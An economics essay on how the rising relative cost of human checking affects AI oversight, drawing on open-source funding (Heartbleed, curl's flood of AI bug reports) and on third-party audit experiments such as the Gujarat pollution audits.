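How much people spend on checking depends on how readily they give it up when its relative price rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Two things are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, use a standard formula for the division of income between AI and labor. Applied to checking and making, it becomes

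spending on checking / spending on making = k × (price of checking / price of making)^(1 − σ)

where k is a constant. In the example, the relative price of checking rises a hundredfold. The table shows how people would then divide the same 1,100 hours, having started with 9 percent of them on checking.

| σ | Share of hours spent on checking | Units made | Units checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always used together) | 91% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
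| 0.5 (complements) | 50% | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 9% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.1% | 110,000 | 11 |

If checking and making are complements, people check more units than before and devote a larger share of their spending to checking. If the two are substitutes, checking almost disappears. Catalini and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between work that AI can measure and the human judgment needed to steer and verify it, mainly to keep their model simple. On that assumption, people would do as many checks as before and leave 99 of every 100 units unchecked.

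Making and checking aircraft parts are strong complements, because a part is useless without certification. But someone who wants ideas for a party might well prefer a hundred unchecked suggestions to ten checked ones. Without guarantees or compulsory audits, customers can't see which sellers check their products, so sellers may skip checking even where a fault would do serious harm.

There is some evidence that inputs in the economy as a whole are complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses used far more computing power, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of income on it. This is what happens when inputs are complements, but we can't tell from it whether the buyers of a particular AI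 product would give up checking.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when they limit what the whole economy can produce. If tasks are complements, doing some of them infinitely well still leaves output limited by the others. Suppose the automated tasks account for a share s of GDP. Making them infinitely productive, while changing nothing else, gives

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

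Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 50 percent with σ at 0.5, or by less than 20 percent with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. The gains are small partly because the formula assumes everyone else stays in their old jobs, like the makers who couldn't learn to check.

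Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which people must do 5 percent of tasks forever. Automating the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 if σ is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model. Catalini and colleagues describe verification as the ultimate weak link, meaning that even 1 percent of essential human oversight could hold back an economy in which AI did everything else.

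Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, the price of human work relative to machine work would double about every 19 years. The estimate depends on when businesses automated each task, and Jones and Tonetti got those dates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If automation was half as fast as those dates imply, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

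Baumol's hopeful conclusion also depends on timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can disrupt the whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might not enrich the economy much, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If the dangers arrive decades earlier, people will have to pay for oversight before AI has made them much richer.

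### When experts' pay rises faster than their efficiency

In Baumol's model all workers are alike and earn the same wage. Catalini and colleagues describe a "verification cost disease" that depends on differences between them. In their formula for the cost of verification, w × t / S, experience (S) saves time but also raises the wage (w). Verification gets more expensive with experience only if pay rises by a larger percentage than experience does:

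(percentage rise in w) / (percentage rise in S) > 1

If a beginner takes an hour to check a contract and charges $100, and an expert with twice the experience takes half an hour, the expert's check costs $75 at $150 an hour but $125 at $250 an hour. Catalini and colleagues think experts' pay often rises steeply enough to make their checks more expensive than a beginner's, but they don't estimate how often.

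Over time, the cost of a check rises if experts' hourly pay grows faster than the number of checks they can do in an hour. Automation could raise that pay. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), that automating some tasks can raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain, and so workers' income. But AI tools can also make experts faster. If checkers achieved the 1.8-fold speed-up from METR's pilot study, their pay could rise by 80 percent without raising the cost of a check.

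Public and nonprofit evaluators compete for staff with AI companies, where Barnes reported that pay was rising fast. At AVERI's planned cost of $464,000 per person, the $28 million requested for CAISI would support about 60 people. If competition raised the cost to $1 million per person, the same budget would support only 28, and each would have to complete more than twice as many evaluations to maintain the total.

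A pay gap alone does not prove that oversight has Baumol's cost disease. An evaluator that always pays half as much as AI companies may keep enough staff who care about the work, and its costs will be stable if pay everywhere is stable. But if companies keep raising pay, the evaluator must raise its own or accept a growing gap. Baumol thought pay in one activity could lag behind pay in another for a while, but not indefinitely unless the lagging activity was dying out. Barnes's report fits the first half of Catalini and colleagues' condition, that pay is rising quickly. The second half depends on how much more an evaluator can do in an hour than a few years ago. The improvement is probably small for slow checks, such as judging safeguards against rare accidents.

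### Where the next experts will come from

If pay for checking rises, more people should want to learn to do it, and the extra supply should eventually hold pay down. That could fail to happen if AI takes the junior jobs in which people learn. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment was stable or grew where AI mostly assisted them.

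Wong cites two other studies that found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in exposed occupations through 2024, while early-career hiring shrank. One would expect this if employers still need experienced judgment but need less routine work. However, a weak economy can also reduce hiring of young people, and many of those not hired would never have become expert checkers.

More schooling may not make up for the lost jobs. In Catalini and colleagues' model, education and practice are complements, so a graduate with no practice gains little from another year of courses. They cite robotic surgery, where trainees got less hands-on experience and had to learn unofficially. An hour of simulated practice may also teach less than an hour of real work. If it teaches half as much, a junior lawyer who has lost 500 hours of routine work a year needs 1,000 hours of simulation to replace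 them. At $50 an hour, that would cost $50,000 a year in pay alone.

An employer may be unwilling to pay for training junior experts because they can leave once trained. Suppose training costs $100,000 and makes a junior worth $150,000 more to any employer. If half of all trainees leave for rivals as soon as they finish, the employer gets back an average of $75,000 per trainee, $25,000 less than it spent. The training is still worth its cost to society, since the trainees' skills are just as useful elsewhere. A public evaluator that keeps losing staff to AI companies faces a similar loss, though its former staff may improve the companies' own safety work.

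Experts also help to automate their own work, because developers can use their corrections of an AI system's mistakes to train the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" because each expert earns good money from the corrections while reducing the future demand for experts. Refusing is pointless for most of them, since a rival with similar experience can sell the same corrections. This counteracts the cost disease, because the kinds of checks that experts have already done many times become cheaper. The loss of junior jobs would therefore do the most harm if AI soon learned to handle familiar cases but unfamiliar ones still required people ten or twenty years from now.

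### If AI takes over the checking

The Baumol effect makes checking expensive only while people have to do it. Baumol recognized that technology could get around this limit. Musicians can't play a quintet any faster, but recordings and broadcasts let millions of people hear it for almost nothing. Similarly, an automated test applies an expert's judgment to many cases at almost no cost.

If AI learns to check its own output reliably, the rise in relative price will shift to whatever work people still do slowly. Suppose that each unit in the earlier example also requires 0.05 hours of discussion with the customer about what it should do. If AI cuts production to 0.01 hours and checking to 0.001 hours, the discussion will account for 82 percent of the cost and the check for less than 2 percent, so a firm will save almost nothing by skipping the check.

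Wong describes a shift of this kind at IKEA. The company introduced a chatbot in 2021, and within two years it was answering about 47 percent of customers' questions. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. Wong argues that some work will always remain with people because it depends on experience that no training data contains, such as a teacher's sense that a student has stopped listening. As AI gets cheaper, people spend more of their money on such work, and the wages of those who can do it rise.

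Other economists doubt that slow human work will limit growth for long. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. If that is right, the economy could afford far more oversight within a few years, and much of that oversight would need little human labor.

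Some oversight may stay slow because people want it to. Baumol distinguished work in which labor is only a means to a product from work in which the labor is itself the product. Buyers don't care how much labor went into an air conditioner, but a concert audience has come to hear people play. A public hearing on whether to release a powerful AI system is closer to the concert. AI could summarize the evidence in seconds, but the people affected may still want officials they can vote out to hear their objections and make the decision.

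## What open-source software shows about voluntary funding

Many people write and maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and copy for free. The work is slow and skilled, and no user fee or tax pays for it. This makes open-source software the largest test so far of whether people will voluntarily fund something that costs nothing to copy. Much of the work is checking, because maintainers review other people's changes and fix the faults that users report.

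### Why people give software away

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) why programmers would work on something they couldn't sell. Some use the software themselves and fix faults that get in their way. Others gain later, because good public code shows employers what its author can do and earns the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole expected this second motive to be strongest where these audiences can see the work and judge how much skill it took.

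Companies contribute too, often because free software makes something else they sell more valuable. Suppose a fault costs a company $20,000 a year and an employee can fix it for $5,000. The company saves money by fixing it, even if a thousand other firms use the fix without paying. No developer would build the $10 million test suite alone, but much open-source software is built in pieces small enough that a single user is willing to pay for each one.

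The same motives leave some work undone. Searching old code for faults that nobody has run into brings little fame and solves no immediate problem for the person who does it.

### What it would cost to replace

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, based on the amount of code, the time programmers would need to write it and their wages. The estimate rises to $8.8 trillion if every firm using a package has to write its own version. On this basis, firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist.

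The larger figure is the most that these firms could lose without open source, since any of them could rewrite the packages it uses. They would probably lose much less, because software companies would write most packages once and sell them to many customers, and some firms would do without. The smaller figure leaves out upkeep, which tends to be underfunded. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also found that about 5 percent of the developers produced more than 95 percent of the value to users.

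### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is reusable code that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In April 2014 security researchers disclosed a fault in it called Heartbleed. A computer could test whether a connection was still open by sending a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If an attacker sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the letter followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and the site's secret encryption keys.

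An outside contributor had written the faulty code, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it missed the error. The error stayed in released versions for two years. The survey company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable.

The OpenSSL project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances. It earned more from consulting, but those customers were paying for features and support they wanted for themselves. Banks and shops that relied on OpenSSL every day had no contract with the project.

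About $9,000 in small donations arrived within days of the disclosure. Within about two weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, whose members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. Pledges from thirteen early members totaled $3.9 million. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. OpenSSL has had a larger team since then, supported by sponsors and customers, so the improvement lasted for this one project.

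The initiative funded several other projects but couldn't reach every project that depended on one or two people, and in 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced it with a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe fault in Log4j, a tool that records what programs do. Volunteers maintained it largely in their spare time. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor to xz, a compression tool, had hidden code in it that would let attackers break into computers. The contributor had spent about two years winning the trust of the project's one overworked maintainer.

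The response to Heartbleed shows that companies will pay quickly once a failure has made the need obvious, but it is much weaker evidence that they will look for the next neglected project.

### When AI agents become the users

AI may reduce the rewards that keep maintainers working. In January 2026 the economists Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann published a model of this in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In vibe coding, a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it, choosing and installing open-source packages. The person may never read a package's documentation, notice that its maintainer sells a paid version, or report a fault.

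In the model, each developer writes a package, finds out how good it is, and decides whether to release it. Releasing a package takes effort, so developers do it only if the package will attract enough users. Each user brings the developer a reward, which may be money, reputation or a job offer. The number of released packages is proportional to the reward per user. Developers build new packages out of existing ones, so losing good packages also makes new ones harder to write.

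Even without AI, this model has too few packages because developers receive only a small part of the value they create. When the model is calibrated to outside data, development costs about 0.1 percent of what users gain.

AI then pushes in two directions. It makes packages easier to use and build on, which lowers the cost of writing new ones. But if only direct users bring a reward, it also cuts the reward by the share of use that goes through AI. When that share is 70 percent, the calibration makes software about 1.49 times as productive. Existing software counts for a third of what goes into new software, and human labor for the rest, so the cost of development becomes

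1.49^(−1/3) = 0.88

or 12 percent less than before. To keep as many developers at work as before, the reward can't fall below

1.49^(−0.3) = 0.89

of its old level, a drop of about 11 percent. The exponent is small because developers respond much more to rewards than to better tools. In the calibration, a 1 percent cut in the reward drives away 1.25 percent of developers, while a 1 percent rise in productivity attracts only 0.375 percent more.

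The actual drop would be 70 percent. The number of released packages would also fall by 70 percent, and the formulas imply that users would end up about 36 percent worse off, even though AI made each remaining package easier to use. Before the decline, the number of developers would rise by about 16 percent while they have AI tools but users still visit projects themselves, so early growth in activity would not refute the model.

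Suppose a maintainer earned $1 from each of 100 users, and 70 of them switch to AI. The maintainer needs about $89 to carry on.

| What happens after the switch | Maintainer's income | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI users bring nothing | $30 | No |
| AI users bring 50 cents each | $65 | No |
| AI users bring 84 cents each | $89 | Just |
| AI users bring nothing, but half the original $100 came from grants | $65 | No |
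| AI users bring nothing, but 84 percent of the original $100 came from grants | $89 | Just |
| AI users bring nothing, but AI triples the number of users | $90 | Just |

The last row drops the model's assumption that the number of users is fixed. If AI brought in enough new users, the direct users among them could replace those who had left.

### Tailwind and other evidence

Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, looks like a typical case of the harm the model predicts. Tailwind Labs, the company behind it, sold extras to people who came to read the documentation. InfoQ (2026) reports that downloads rose while traffic to the documentation fell 40 percent. In January 2026 the founder, Adam Wathan, said that revenue had fallen nearly 80 percent and that the company had laid off three-quarters of its engineers.

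Lost visits may not explain the whole drop in revenue, because revenue fell twice as far as traffic. Tailwind's paid products included ready-made page designs, and an AI agent can now produce a design on request. That would hurt Tailwind's sales even if everyone still read its documentation. Companies including Google and Vercel became sponsors after the layoffs became public, so Tailwind, like OpenSSL, attracted help after the damage was done.

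Koren and colleagues later ran experiments with six coding models. According to *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This supports the first link in the argument, that use can grow without a similar growth in attention, but it doesn't establish that maintainers then give up.

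An earlier generation of tools had milder effects. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code and that fully supported the programming language Python but not R. The paper compared 1,351 packages that existed in both languages before and after October 2021, when access to Copilot widened from under 5,000 people to about 100,000. Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3 percent relative to the R versions. Forks, the copies that programmers make to work on a package, rose by 2.6 percent.

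Engagement therefore grew a little, though more slowly than use. But new projects increasingly relied on the packages that other projects already relied on most, and this reduced variety by the equivalent of about 28 packages out of 961. Models like Copilot's suggested the most relied-upon quarter of packages 2.33 times as often. Batikas considers the estimate a lower bound because an agent can choose a package alone, whereas with autocomplete a person still decides.

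The productivity figure in the calibration may also be out of date. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They found that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of code changes by 180 percent, but the gains in finished software were much smaller. Even if software became 2.8 times as productive, matching the full 180 percent increase, that would offset only a 27 percent fall in the reward in the model. To offset a 70 percent fall, AI would have to make software about 55 times as productive. The pessimistic result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about where maintainers' rewards come from.

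### Who actually pays for open source

Employers are clearly a major source of support for open-source software, and much of the work depends little on visits to a documentation page. The 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey estimated that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as their employees' labor. That is nearly twice the cost of rewriting the most widely used packages once. The total is uncertain because the survey extrapolated from the organizations that replied.

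An employee whose company needs a package to work has a reason to maintain it regardless of how other people use it. In the model, a project can survive the switch to AI if at least 84 percent of its reward doesn't depend on how other people use it. Large shared projects such as Linux, where many companies pay the developers, may well reach that level, but a small library whose author maintains it for the reputation it brings probably would not. A total for the whole industry doesn't show how many projects would reach it.

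Chad Whitacre (2026) objects more broadly in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, arguing that open source is a way for a community to develop software and was never a business model. On this view, Tailwind Labs subsidized an open-source project by selling something else, and open source can survive the failure of that subsidy. Whitacre cites OpenClaw as a counterexample. Its creator built it by vibe coding, and it became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within three months. Whitacre worked for Sentry, a company that funds open source, and helps run two of the funding schemes the post recommends.

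OpenClaw shows that people will still start projects, but its popularity in the first three months is little evidence of who will maintain it in ten years. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a case more relevant to maintenance. Balter had almost abandoned a 15-year-old website plugin because catching up on repairs was more trouble than ignoring them. AI agents took over the tedious work, while Balter still reads every change and makes the decisions. Review now takes minutes instead of evenings. Koren's model includes this kind of time saving for people writing new packages, but it may matter more for maintaining old ones.

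Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 72 percent of companies built on open source reported that AI had helped on balance. The survey would miss companies that had already closed, and it covered businesses rather than unpaid maintainers.

AI may also weaken the reason to share code at all. Bleasel (2026) notes in *The value of open source* that Cal.com, a maker of scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026, and that more maintainers have stopped accepting changes from outsiders. If an AI agent can rebuild a product from its public code in a week, the product's owner may prefer to keep the code secret. Bleasel replies that open-source code was always easy to copy, and that users value being able to inspect and repair it, the community around it, and the maintainers' knowledge of the problem, none of which a copy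 includes.

Outside contributions have become less valuable to some open-source projects as AI has made them easier to produce. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool that finds errors in code, has stopped paying contributors, and that Rust, Godot and curl have tightened their rules. The shortage at some projects may have shifted from people who write code to people who review it.

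### What happened to curl

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described in unusual detail how AI changed the work of checking security reports.

The curl project used to pay a bounty to anyone who found a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. AI then made reports almost free to write. If a report costs $1 to generate and has a 1 percent chance of earning a $500 reward, sending it makes an expected profit of $4, although 99 out of 100 of them waste a maintainer's time. During 2025, about a fifth of the reports to curl were AI-generated junk, some with invented functions and faked crashes. Stenberg closed the bounty on February 1, 2026.

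Junk reports then almost disappeared, but other reports kept coming. *High-Quality Chaos*, which Stenberg wrote in April 2026, describes a change in the nature of the reports from March onwards. Their number had doubled again, and about 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of it. The end of the bounty and better AI models could both have improved the reports, but Stenberg's account doesn't show how much either contributed.

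In May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that would have been two months' worth, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of May 18. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) describes a strain the project had never experienced before. In October, about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed. If each took four hours, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

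By then every report involved AI to some extent, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called them typically accurate but far too long. Ignoring them would leave users exposed and fail the customers who buy support from several curl developers, because that support includes secure releases. These contracts pay for part of the checking that protects everybody else, much as OpenSSL's consulting once did.

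AI tools have clearly become useful for finding faults in software. Engineers at the security company Aisle, working with AI tools for about a year, found 35 vulnerabilities that curl has since published, more than any other group or person (Stenberg, *A curl audit by Aisle*, 2026). Stenberg credits the skilled people who backed up the tools. Other searches produced fewer serious finds. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg's letter of June 12 appeared, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

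In November Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real ones (all of low severity), 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that described no bug, and one that was completely wrong. Following that last report's recommendation would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11 percent success rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15 to 16 percent, because curl had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

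Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing. The service suggested patches for several problems, and a few were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to read the long report and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still open about two weeks later. Many of the bugs had never affected a user, and Stenberg is considering whether curl should leave the program if the program keeps finding such trivial ones.

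Finding faults has thus become much cheaper than dealing with them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security products, so its example may not be neutral. A good filter could also remove many findings before anyone read them, but even if it removed nine in ten, review would still cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

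curl has responded with new rules instead of a new source of money. Each contributor may now have only two proposed changes open at a time, as Stenberg's letter of October 24 explains, a limit similar to arXiv's cap on papers. Since October 26 the project has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this lets anyone help to assess a problem and check the fix. It also gives attackers more time to exploit the fault before most users have the repair. Maintainers accepted this risk because they were overloaded, so part of the cost of the shortage now falls on curl's users.

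### Four ways to pay maintainers

**Sharing AI revenue.** Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify model", in which AI companies pay maintainers according to how often coding agents use their packages. The agents' software could easily record this use. If coding tools earned $10 billion a year and passed on 1 percent, maintainers would share $100 million. Whitacre once suggested a similar charge on cloud companies' invoices, talked to a couple of the companies, and concluded that the coordination and will needed were "quite costly". Each AI company would prefer its rivals to pay. Paying per use would also favour the packages that models already recommend most and give maintainers a reason to inflate the count.

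Members of the Open Source Pledge promise to give maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Sentry, which started the pledge, raised its own open-source funding budget from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 (Miricioiu, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, 2026). Sentry sells tools to programmers, who may think better of a company that supports their work. A bank that depends on the same packages has less to gain from giving. Companies can also stop giving at any time.

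Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, originally called the Sovereign Tech Fund, has funded open-source infrastructure since 2022. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, or roughly €400,000 each. Because taxpayers provide the money, the agency can pay for upkeep that no single company wants to fund, and it can do so before a disaster happens. One large grant gave the GNOME desktop €1 million for improvements, including accessibility for disabled users. Users in every other country also benefit from the agency's spending, but Germany can't charge them for it.

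**Grants from AI companies.** In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By Contrast's figures, this would pay for the review of about 98 large scans, not counting the cost of repairs. In April Anthropic also announced up to $100 million in credits for using its model to find vulnerabilities, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The credits weren't only for open source, but the balance between credits and donations is the reverse of what curl needs, because computing finds faults cheaply and the shortage is of people's time to assess and repair them.

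A few million dollars can make a visible difference to a project such as OpenSSL, where funding two salaries tripled the full-time staff. None of these schemes comes close to the billions that employers spend on their staff's contributions to open-source software. Counting grants is also easier than learning whether they prevented a failure. A funder with more applicants than money could choose at random among equally good projects, then compare how quickly the funded and unfunded projects fixed serious faults over the next few years.

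The groups that generate reports could also pay for checking them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This moves the cost of weeding out false alarms to companies that can afford it. If those companies also had to supply a tested fix with each report, maintainers would only have to do the final review.

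### How far the comparison with safety work goes

The software tools that evaluators use fit the open-source pattern well. A developer that tests its own models gains from fixing the testing software and loses little by sharing the fix. Improvements come in small pieces, and each may be worth its full cost to a single user. Test suites are harder to fund this way because someone has to build most of a suite before anyone can use it.

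Safety work may also develop curl's problem. If AI agents search models for dangerous behaviour, they could produce thousands of plausible findings at little cost, and skilled people would have to decide which mattered. A grant that paid only for the search would add to their backlog.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker when the benefits of safety work go to outsiders. A company that uses curl can lose customers and data if curl fails, so it has a reason to repair the software. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay for a study that could prevent one. The people who would bear the rest may not know the study exists and, unlike a programmer with a broken package, can't do the work themselves.

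Outsiders often lack access as well as motive. Anyone can read curl's code, propose a fix and build a reputation on the result. Someone who finds a fault in a closed AI model can usually only report it and hope that the developer acts. People who do confidential evaluations also have less to show a future employer, so the signalling motive that Lerner and Tirole described is weaker for them.

Heartbleed brought in millions of dollars within weeks because the damage was easy to understand and people could still repair it. A minor AI accident might have the same effect on safety funding. But if nobody could repair the harm, the money would have to arrive before the failure. Open source has seldom raised large sums before a failure without employers who needed the work or a government willing to pay.

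## Does it matter who pays the checker?

Employers and governments that pay for checking also choose who does it, and a checker who disappoints them may not get another contract. In most industries, the company under inspection picks its auditor, pays the bill and receives the report, which researchers call "auditee pays". An auditor who reports many faults may lose the client to one who reports fewer. It is hard to measure how far this distorts the findings because outsiders seldom learn what an honest audit would have found, though four economists did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

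### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to file a yearly audit with the state regulator. Each factory hires a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and sample its air and water emissions. An audit firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

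With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a new kind of audit.

| | Ordinary audits (240 factories) | Reformed audits (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average, open to bargaining | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
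| Re-checks | None that the auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of the ordinary factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as legal when only 56 percent were.

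The reform cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more violations where the factory hadn't hired them, so an influx of more honest auditors can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained. In the reformed group, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

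Factories in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the ordinary group's. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall from about 191 to 148 milligrams per liter, against a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

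The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air, and a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which change made auditors honest?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still made up the readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept attracting business. At the old fee, even an honest auditor couldn't have afforded the laboratory work.

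There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers did not randomize that change, so something else happening at the same time could have caused the increase. Auditors in the ordinary group became more accurate after a surprise re-check, which tentatively suggests that re-checks help even when the factory pays.

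So the experiment supports the package of reforms as a whole, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if only the payer changed. It also did not test a levy, because the factories in the reformed group paid nothing for their audits. Nor did the reforms get more factories to file audits. Each year about 30 percent of the reformed group filed none, much as before the experiment.

### Credit ratings before 2008

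Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but ratings are easy to copy, which makes it hard to charge everyone who uses them. Since the 1970s the largest agencies have mostly charged the companies that issue the debt, and those companies can choose whichever agency gives the highest grade. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages that later collapsed in value.

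Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link errors in ratings to money. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that judged bundles of debt at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to selling them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, this suggests that an evaluator can benefit from keeping its analysts away from its sales staff. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

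Neither study was an experiment, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings. The mortgage failures also had causes besides conflicts of interest. Many analysts wrongly assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

### Company audits after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie say it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American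 financial markets, wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Instead, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Listed companies and securities brokers must pay a fee to fund it. For 2026, public companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

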